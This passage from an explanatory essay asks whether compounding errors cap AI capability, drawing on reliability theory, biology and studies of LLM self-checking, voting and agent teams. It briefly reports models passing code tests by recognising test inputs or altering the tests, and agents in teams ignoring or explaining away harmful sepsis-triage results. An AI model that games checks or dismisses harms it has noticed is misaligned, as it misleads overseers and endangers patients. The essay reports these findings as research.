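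However, this experiment measured variance between runs from different starting points, not between repeated runs from the same one. The networks always chose the most likely token, so the same starting point always led to the same end point.

### A larger share of a smaller error

Variance can make up a rising share of error while total error falls, so a rising share does not necessarily support premise 2. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.60 and a variance of 0.40, and a larger one has 0.10 and 0.20. Total error falls from 1.00 to 0.30, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67% because bias² shrinks proportionally more than variance.

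In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues write that total error falls as models get larger, and that error-incoherence describes what the errors look like, not how often they happen. Their results are therefore not evidence that capability stops growing. If total error on the same questions stopped falling or began to rise as models grew, that would be evidence of a ceiling.

Inconsistent errors can also be easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. For Model 4 in the table of four models, averaging eight answers would cut variance from 0.32 to 0.04, and therefore total error from 0.40 to 0.12. Averaging would not reduce Model 1's error, because Model 1 is always wrong in the same way.

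An agent can't average over several attempts when its actions are irreversible, such as sending an email. Inconsistent errors therefore still limit its reliability, because it will sometimes fail at tasks it can do.

### Criticism of the "hot mess" paper

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", which usually suggests that a system is confused or works against itself. By this measure, Model 1 in the table is completely coherent although it is always wrong, and Model 4 is mostly incoherent although it is usually right. Varied behaviour can also be a sign of skill. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent is to choose at random, and a novelist might want ten different suggestions from a model.

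A second criticism concerned the paper's conclusions about future AI. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the failures of very capable systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that experiments on exams and small networks provide very little evidence about such systems. They also thought the paper overemphasized the cases where larger models were less coherent, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments.

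Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. In their revised summary, they refer to "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They still regard their results as a piece of evidence about how future systems will fail, but they acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to open-ended goals because it needs a clear right answer to compare with.

A third criticism is that the experiments don't show why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. The simplest explanation is that harder questions cause both. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question helps to rule this out, but for some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering.

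The experiment with reasoning budgets is a more direct test because the researchers chose how much reasoning to allow. With larger budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models go back and correct their mistakes. Error-incoherence should have risen if longer reasoning made errors less consistent, so the result makes it unlikely that long reasoning is harmful in itself. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is having trouble with the question.

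## How complex systems stay reliable with unreliable parts

Errors limit AI only if nobody can correct them with an acceptable amount of resources, which is premise 4 of the general argument. Mathematicians and biologists studied this problem long before language models existed, because computers and animals both have huge numbers of parts that sometimes fail.

### Voting among copies

A simple way to correct errors is to do the same work three times and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

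3p² − 2p³

With p at 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so tripling the work makes errors about 34 times rarer.

Now suppose that all three copies share one error in ten, perhaps because they all received the same faulty input. Each copy's 1% error rate then consists of 0.1% shared error and 0.9% separate error. Voting reduces the separate part to about 0.024% but leaves the shared part as it was, so the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. Adding more copies hardly helps:

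| Copies voting | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if one mistake in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10002% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error in the last column below 0.1%. These figures are for questions with two possible answers, where all the wrong copies give the same answer. With more possible answers, copies that err independently often give different wrong answers, which are easier to outvote.

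### When the vote counters also fail

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine could be reliable if all its parts sometimes failed, including the parts that count the votes. These lectures appeared in print in 1956. They describe machines built from simple switches, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε. If a switch takes a majority vote of three independent inputs, each wrong with probability η, its own output is wrong with probability

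ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose three copies of a circuit each make errors 1% of the time, independently, and the switch that takes their majority vote also makes errors 1% of the time. The result is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy without a vote. A single output can't be more reliable than the last switch that produces it.

Voting is still useful because errors build up over many steps, and a vote can undo most of the build-up. Suppose the copies are now wrong 10% of the time. If the switches fail 1% of the time, one round of voting cuts the error to 3.7%, a second cuts it to 1.4%, and further rounds hold it at about 1.03%. But if the switches fail 20% of the time, the error rises to 22% after one round and 27% after two, and eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The threshold between these outcomes is a switch failure rate of ε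 = 1/6, or about 17%.

A useful machine has to combine different signals as well as vote on copies of the same signal. Von Neumann alternated computing steps with voting steps, and proved that this works for any computation if the switches fail less than 0.73% of the time. However, the number of switches roughly tripled with each extra step in the longest chain. For a chain of 160 steps, this multiplies the size of the machine by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann put at somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. If no method needed fewer switches, premise 4 would be correct for machines of this kind.

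### A much cheaper design

Von Neumann's other design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. After every computing step, a restoring stage combines randomly chosen wires from the bundle and pushes the share of wires that are on back towards 0% or 100%.

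This design needs switches that fail less than 1.07% of the time. For switches that fail 0.5% of the time, the results are:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation | Operations completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 34 | 23 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

The middle column uses recalculated values from Michael Godfrey's edition of the lectures, which are slightly higher than von Neumann's. Like LeCun's argument, the last column assumes that malfunctions are independent and permanent.

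Doubling the bundle from 10,000 wires to 20,000 lets the machine run about 300 million times as long. Every 1,200 or so extra wires make malfunctions ten times rarer, so a computation ten times as large needs only about 1,200 more wires in each bundle.

This approach requires very high redundancy from the start, though. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time but not unreasonable for components as small as brain cells. Even so, the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

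### Later bounds

Researchers have since shown that any machine that would need n perfect switches can be built from a number of unreliable ones proportional to n log n (Gács, 1986). If n grows from a million to a billion, the machine becomes 1,000 times larger, but the number of unreliable switches needed to replace each perfect one grows only about 1.5 times, because it is proportional to log n.

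Some tasks do require this logarithmic factor. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proved this for deciding whether a list of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, so the machine has to transmit every digit many times. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that for "almost all" functions, the redundancy needed per switch does not grow with the size of the machine. However, almost all functions are patternless, and very few of them are useful.

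Other work has found the highest failure rate that any design can tolerate. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) proved that von Neumann's boundary of 1/6 is exact for three-input switches if each output feeds only one other switch. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) showed that the limit is about 8.9% for two-input switches. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) derived a formula for odd numbers of inputs, which gives limits of 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven. If outputs can feed several switches, the exact limit for three inputs is unknown, but it is at most about 21%, according to a bound discussed in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025).

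No number of spare parts helps if each part fails more often than these limits allow, but the limits don't restrict how many parts a machine can have.

### How genomes grew longer

Living things face a similar problem when they copy their genomes, which are long chains of four kinds of chemical letter. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the chemist Manfred Eigen studied how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information.

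Suppose a molecule has L letters and miscopies each one with probability u. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If the original reproduces s times as fast as its mutants, it survives in the long run only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1. Its length must therefore satisfy

L < ln(s)/u

Beyond that length, copying creates faulty versions faster than natural selection removes them, and the information is lost. The maximum lengths for some example values are:

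| Copying error per letter | Original reproduces 2 times as fast | Original reproduces 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 letters | 230 letters |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 letters | 23,000 letters |
| 1 in 1 billion | 690 million letters | 2.3 billion letters |

The maximum length of a genome depends far more on copying accuracy than on reproductive advantage. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls a 1% error rate quite optimistic for early life, and estimates that it would limit a genome to about 100 letters, enough to encode a protein with only 33 building blocks. More accurate copying would have required specialised proteins, which need a longer genome, which needs more accurate copying. *Hypercycle* describes this vicious circle, known as Eigen's paradox.

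The human genome has about 3 billion letters, although anyone who had seen only those first molecules might have concluded that life could never become complex.

Part of the explanation is that the formula is too simple. It assumes one good sequence and mutants that are all equally bad but not lethal. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that the threshold can move or disappear under other assumptions. For example, if three-quarters of copying errors were harmless, the maximum length would be about four times as great. The limit also applies only to what "a single replicative unit" can store, according to a passage by Eigen and Peter Schuster quoted in Altenberg's *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (2019). Several short molecules that helped copy each other could have held more information between them.

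Better copying probably made the largest difference. Most families of RNA viruses can't correct copying errors and have genomes of fewer than 15,000 letters, according to *The Enzymatic Activity of the nsp14 Exoribonuclease Is Critical for Replication*. The nidoviruses, which include the coronaviruses, have the longest RNA genomes known. *The Footprint of Genome Architecture in the Largest Genome Expansion* reports that nidoviruses with genomes of more than 20,000 letters have an enzyme that can remove wrong letters from the end of a growing copy. When researchers disabled this enzyme in the SARS virus and a mouse coronavirus, the viruses accumulated many more mutations.

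Organisms with DNA genomes copy them much more accurately still. The bacterium *E. coli* has a genome of 4.6 million letters and miscopies about one letter in 2 billion, so only about one copy in 400 contains a new mutation. Its genome is hundreds of times longer than a typical RNA virus's, yet a copy is much more likely to have no errors.

RNA viruses may be unable to make the same change. *A planarian nidovirus expands the limits of RNA genome size* describes accuracy, genome size and complexity as interdependent, so that a lack of one limits the others. A limit can therefore hold for one kind of system but not for one that is built differently.

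### Cancer in large animals

Cells also make copying errors when they divide, and some of these lead to cancer. If every cell carried the same small risk, almost all large animals would get cancer. For example, if an animal the size of a person had a lifetime risk of 1%, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells would have a risk of 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%.

Whales are about that much heavier than people, but they do not get cancer at anything like that rate. This is Peto's paradox, named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that size does have the expected effect within a species, since taller people get more cancer than shorter ones.

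Biologists disagree about whether the paradox still stands. In *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared species across the four main classes of land vertebrates and found that larger species get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Butler and Baker's team misunderstood Peto, who predicted that risk should scale with the number of cells. Simons (2025) similarly argues in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale* that a small increase doesn't resolve the paradox because the predicted increase is far larger.

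The size of the increase is still uncertain, and *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* uses the paradox to examine how the choice of statistical method affects the answer. The two sides' main claims are compatible, because larger species can get somewhat more cancer and still get far less than their number of cells would predict. In that case, error rises with complexity, as premise 2 says, but better defences prevent most of the rise.

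Researchers have some evidence about what these defences are. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they evolved larger bodies. Elephants have 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* lists these extra copies among several possible explanations. Another is that cells in large animals use energy more slowly, which may damage their DNA less.

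Slower energy use probably explains only a small part of the difference. An animal's total energy use grows roughly with its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 1,000 times heavier uses about 5.6 times less energy per kilogram. Even if DNA damage fell by the same factor, other defences would have to reduce the risk per cell by a further factor of almost 200 to cancel the effect of size. Those defences also use energy. Hamilton (2026) suggests that AI agents may likewise need error rates that fall over time if they are to complete very long tasks.

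### Noise in thin nerve fibres

Noise limits how small a brain's parts can be. Nerve signals depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open and close partly at random. A thick nerve fibre has so many channels that the randomness mostly averages out, but in a very thin one, a single channel that opens by chance may set off a false signal.

In the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, nerve fibres more than half a micrometre thick carried signals reliably, but noise could affect thinner ones. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, modelled sections of nerve cells less than 5 micrometres across produced more than ten false signals a second, and those less than 2 micrometres across produced about 30. Fibres therefore can't keep evolving to be thinner so that more fit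 into the same skull.

*Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* explains that this noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many channels and extra energy to run them.

Von Neumann's bundles improve much faster than averaging does because their signals have only two valid levels. If some wires in a "yes" bundle go wrong, the restoring stage can push the bundle back to "yes". Averaging a continuous quantity gives a better estimate but no fixed level to return to. The resources needed for correction therefore depend heavily on whether a system can detect a valid state and restore it.

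### When correction can keep up

Each of these systems has a maximum complexity that depends on its error rate and method of repair. A machine with bundles of 10,000 wires will probably fail within a few billion operations, and a genome copied with a 1% error rate can't grow much beyond 100 letters. Better repair raises the maximum. If current AI systems fail at tasks beyond some length or difficulty, that doesn't show the limit will last, because their methods of repair may improve.

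How quickly the maximum rises depends partly on when repair happens. In Eigen's simple model, natural selection can remove an error only by discarding the whole genome, so a tenth of the error rate allows a genome ten times as long. Von Neumann's machine restores its signals after every step, so a slightly thicker bundle of wires allows ten times as many operations. For an AI agent, this would favour checking each step of a long task over checking only the final result, if the steps can be checked.

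Repair works only if errors are not too frequent. If a system is usually wrong about a yes-or-no question, voting makes it wrong more often. A majority vote of three reduces a 40% error rate to 35% but raises a 60% error rate to 65%.

Errors must also be different enough from one another. Von Neumann included random rewiring in the restoring stage because otherwise a mistake could return to the same switch repeatedly and become permanent. He also assumed that every switch fails at a constant rate regardless of its history, and admitted that this was "an unrealistic assumption".

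The requirement that parts fail independently is a more serious problem for language models than for von Neumann's machines. His theorem concerns parts that are designed correctly but sometimes malfunction. The chips that run a language model rarely fail, and its mistakes come mainly from what it learned. If training taught the model something false, every copy of it may give the same wrong answer, and different models often share mistakes too. Voting reduces random errors but can't remove these shared ones.

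Finally, the repair process must remove more errors than it adds, without using more resources than the system can spare. This is easier when the work can be checked against something reliable. An enzyme that proofreads a genome can use the original strand, and a program that checks a mathematical proof can use the rules of logic. A business plan has no such reference, and its mistakes may not appear until years after someone has acted on it.

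## How AI systems catch errors, and where they cannot

AI systems can look for their own mistakes in several ways, from rereading an answer to having a program check every line of a proof. The checks that catch more errors work on fewer kinds of task.

### Rereading an answer

The simplest check is for a model to reread its answer and correct whatever looks wrong. Before 2025, this often lowered accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 school mathematics problems, then told it to look for mistakes in its answers and try again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

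Part of the reason is that at 95.5% accuracy, a model has about 21 right answers for every wrong one. Rereading helps only if the model is more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and GPT-4 couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that well. Its accuracy rose when the researchers let it retry only its wrong answers.

Reasoning training has made models better at catching their own errors. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models describes one version that learned to reason purely through reinforcement learning, rewarded mainly for correct final answers. Without examples of rereading, it began during training to recheck its steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%, although better rereading probably explains only some of that gain.

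The rewards came from a program that already had the right answers. The model therefore learned to check itself on problems a program could check, and the habit may carry over less well to other problems. Rereading also can't supply missing knowledge, so a model that has learned the wrong birthday for someone will probably miss the error when it rereads its answer.

### Voting among answers

A model can also answer a question many times and choose the most common answer. With 64 answers to each question, the same DeepSeek model's score rose to about 87%, but this took 64 times as much computation.

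Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't suit essays, because two good essays on the same subject almost never match word for word. Like averaging, voting can't remove an error that the model makes on most attempts.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better on a long task when a system votes on every step instead of on the final result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The models in Apple's study began to fail at about eight disks.

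The system makes a separate request to a language model for each move. Each request contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the system puts into the next request. Because no request includes the full history, a long record of earlier moves can't confuse the model.

For each move, the system keeps requesting answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. The right move then wins with probability

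pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This formula gives the following chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error:

| Lead needed (k) | If 90% of answers are right | If 99% are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

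Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) answers on average, where k is the required lead in votes and p is the chance that an answer is right. For a 95% chance of finishing a million moves without an error, a model that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of three votes, which takes about three answers per move. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, to four votes for a billion moves and five for a trillion. The total number of answers for a task of s steps grows in proportion to s ln s, the same slow growth that theorists found for machines built from unreliable switches.

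The low cost depends on dividing the task into small steps. Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, requesting 100 moves at a time would roughly double the total cost, and requesting 1,000 at a time would multiply it by about 17,000. Two answers would rarely agree on all 1,000 moves, so the system would have to request an enormous number of answers before a right one got far enough ahead.

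The system also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Most answers had an error rate of around one in 1,000, but those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, because few answers were that long. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on only one or two moves in the whole task, but without the filter it happened much more often.

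GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, completed the puzzle without an error, using a three-vote lead to choose each move. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks contains everything a model needs to choose the next move, and a program can easily check whether two answers match. The researchers also gave the model the strategy, so it did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Because they knew every correct move, they could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. Few real projects divide into a million small steps that someone can specify in advance.

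A single step that a model usually gets wrong can make the whole task fail. Suppose it is right only 40% of the time on one move and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, the right move wins 23% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes would lower that limit to under 2%. In the actual run, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, although the right answer won.

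Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well models carry out a plan, not how well they devise one. In early experiments, they also had agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also divides neatly into steps.

### Mistakes that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so their errors are less independent than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

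The vote did worse partly because some of the 15 models were weaker than the best one. But their weakness can't explain the whole result. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. At least one of the models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one was right.

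Other tests have found the same pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on a typical question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

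*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On one set of tests, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, voting among different models will become less useful as the models improve.

Flaws in the tests may cause some of this similarity. As models become more accurate, a larger share of the questions they still get wrong may be misleadingly worded or have a mistake in the answer key. Good models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. However, this can't explain cases where a vote scores lower than a single model on the same questions, since the same answer key applies to both.

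### A second model as judge

A second model can read an answer and decide whether to accept it. Unlike voting, this works for essays, plans and other answers that rarely match each other. It usually takes little more than one extra request, and recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

How much a judge model helps depends on how well it recognises the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 20% of all the first model's answers. If the judge shares most of the first model's misconceptions and accepts 90% of its wrong answers, about 19% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is almost no improvement.

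A judge model from another company may help, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that its mistakes won't be fully independent of the first model's. It will probably help more to give the judge information that the first model lacked, such as a search result or the output of a program.

### Running tests

Programmers can check code by running it. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the correct one. This check doesn't depend on a model assessing the code, and an error message can help a model find the fault. Most tests take seconds, so an agent can run them after every change.

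Tests can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. In its 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding contests, DeepMind examined programs that had passed all the tests in older collections of problems and found that 30–60% of the problems that seemed solved were not. Adding many more tests reduced this to 4% in DeepMind's own collection.

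A model may also learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. It can write code that recognises the test inputs, or change the tests. Hiding the tests from the model makes cheating harder but also removes some of the feedback that makes tests useful.

### Checking a proof line by line

The strongest check is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can state a theorem and write its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

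Checking each step of a proof prevents errors from accumulating, however long the proof is. The author can find each rejected step and revise it until it passes. Errors add time and expense, but they don't reach the finished proof.

In late 2026, AI systems used this kind of check on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods, under the usual assumptions. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

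Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and it was formalized in Lean the next day. Thomas Hales's team spent about 11 years, from 2003 to 2014, producing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proofs are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that formal checking now takes far less work.

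On December 2, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude built an operator that does not. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that the argument is five pages long and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

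These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that accumulated error must stop AI from completing long chains of exact reasoning. They don't show how often the systems succeed, because companies rarely publish their failed attempts. Lean also confirms only the theorem as written, so a valid proof may answer the wrong question if the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. People therefore have to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

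### Teams of agents

Large projects often need several agents, which gives errors more ways to spread. Kim and colleagues compared team designs and found that errors spread far more among agents working independently than in centralised teams, where a coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final result.

Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent at searching the web, where agents can usefully look in different places. But every kind of team did at least 39% worse on step-by-step planning.

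Teams of agents lose information because each agent sees only part of the work and has to summarise it for the others. Messages between agents also use up some of the team's budget, leaving less for the task. Adding agents generally reduced performance on tasks where a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results.

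These findings support premise 2 if complexity means the number of agents. But more capable models did better on average under all five arrangements, including the one with a single agent. The added errors came from the way the agents worked together and did not cancel the benefit of using a better model.

Larger teams also take more effort to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and more per agent beyond that. If every agent talks to every other, 8 agents have 28 pairs to keep in agreement and 16 agents have 120. A coordinator reduces this to one connection per agent but becomes a bottleneck, and its mistakes can affect every agent.

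### Why teams may not check

A check catches errors only if someone runs it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

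Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. No program could catch 27 of them and also keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while an average of $1,000 would pay to treat only 14 patients, or half the sepsis cases at best.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

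Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear overall trend between capability and gap size. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, which might seem to support premise 2, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task. Low scores also reflect more than error, because programs that missed more cases usually saved more money.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program, so the team could easily finish without anyone running the whole program on patient data to see which patients it missed. When agents in teams did notice harmful results, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as someone else's job. An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions,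 which is usually what its developers want.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The most effective change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents, even in their worst runs. The added errors were therefore avoidable in a team of nine agents. All the models came from Anthropic, though, and larger teams could have problems that this experiment didn't reveal.

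### Work that needs judgment

Some tasks have no quick check. For example, a research director may not learn for years whether a project was worth funding, and may never learn what a rejected project would have achieved. Models are also harder to train on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's update of November 20, 2026. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

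Models did much better on work that a program could check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check.

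The gap may be closing. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." But METR had only a few judgment tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new suite were estimates. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

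In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that models are only a couple of years behind on these tasks and are improving quickly. He cites a test from the nonprofit Redwood Research that compares models' scores for more than 1,000 conceptual arguments with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

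These results make it unlikely that judgment has a fixed ceiling at the current level. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody can score, because a test needs a standard, such as the experts' ratings. Matching those ratings also doesn't show that a model could recognise a good argument that the experts had misjudged. Todd replies that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others. Epoch AI is more cautious, because developers have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics.

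### Why harder problems need stricter checks

A weak check can be good enough for easy problems and almost useless for hard ones. Suppose a model keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer, and the checker accepts every right answer but also lets through some of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

| Share of attempts that are right | Checker lets through 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.001% |
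|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |

If only one attempt in 100 is right and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will accept about one wrong answer for every right one. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same. The system needs either a better model or a stricter checker.

Sums, logic puzzles and formal proofs can be checked quickly and strictly, as can much of programming if the tests are thorough. A fact may be easy to check if a reliable source contains it. It takes much more time and money to check a new drug, which needs clinical trials, or a long report, which an expert has to read closely. Business strategies and choices of research direction are even harder to check, because the outcome may also depend on luck.

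Many projects combine work that is easy to check with work that is hard to check. An agent designing an experiment can test its code and verify its calculations, but it may have no quick way to tell whether the experiment is worth doing, and better checks on the code won't fix a badly chosen question.

When checks are inexpensive and strict, errors mainly make a task cost more to run, and in the million-step experiment that cost grew only slightly faster than the length of the task. Errors can limit how reliable a system can be if the checks are weak, because it may produce a good answer that no one can tell from the bad ones. That limit can rise as models become better judges, but if better models' mistakes are also more alike, their judgments may improve more slowly than their accuracy suggests.
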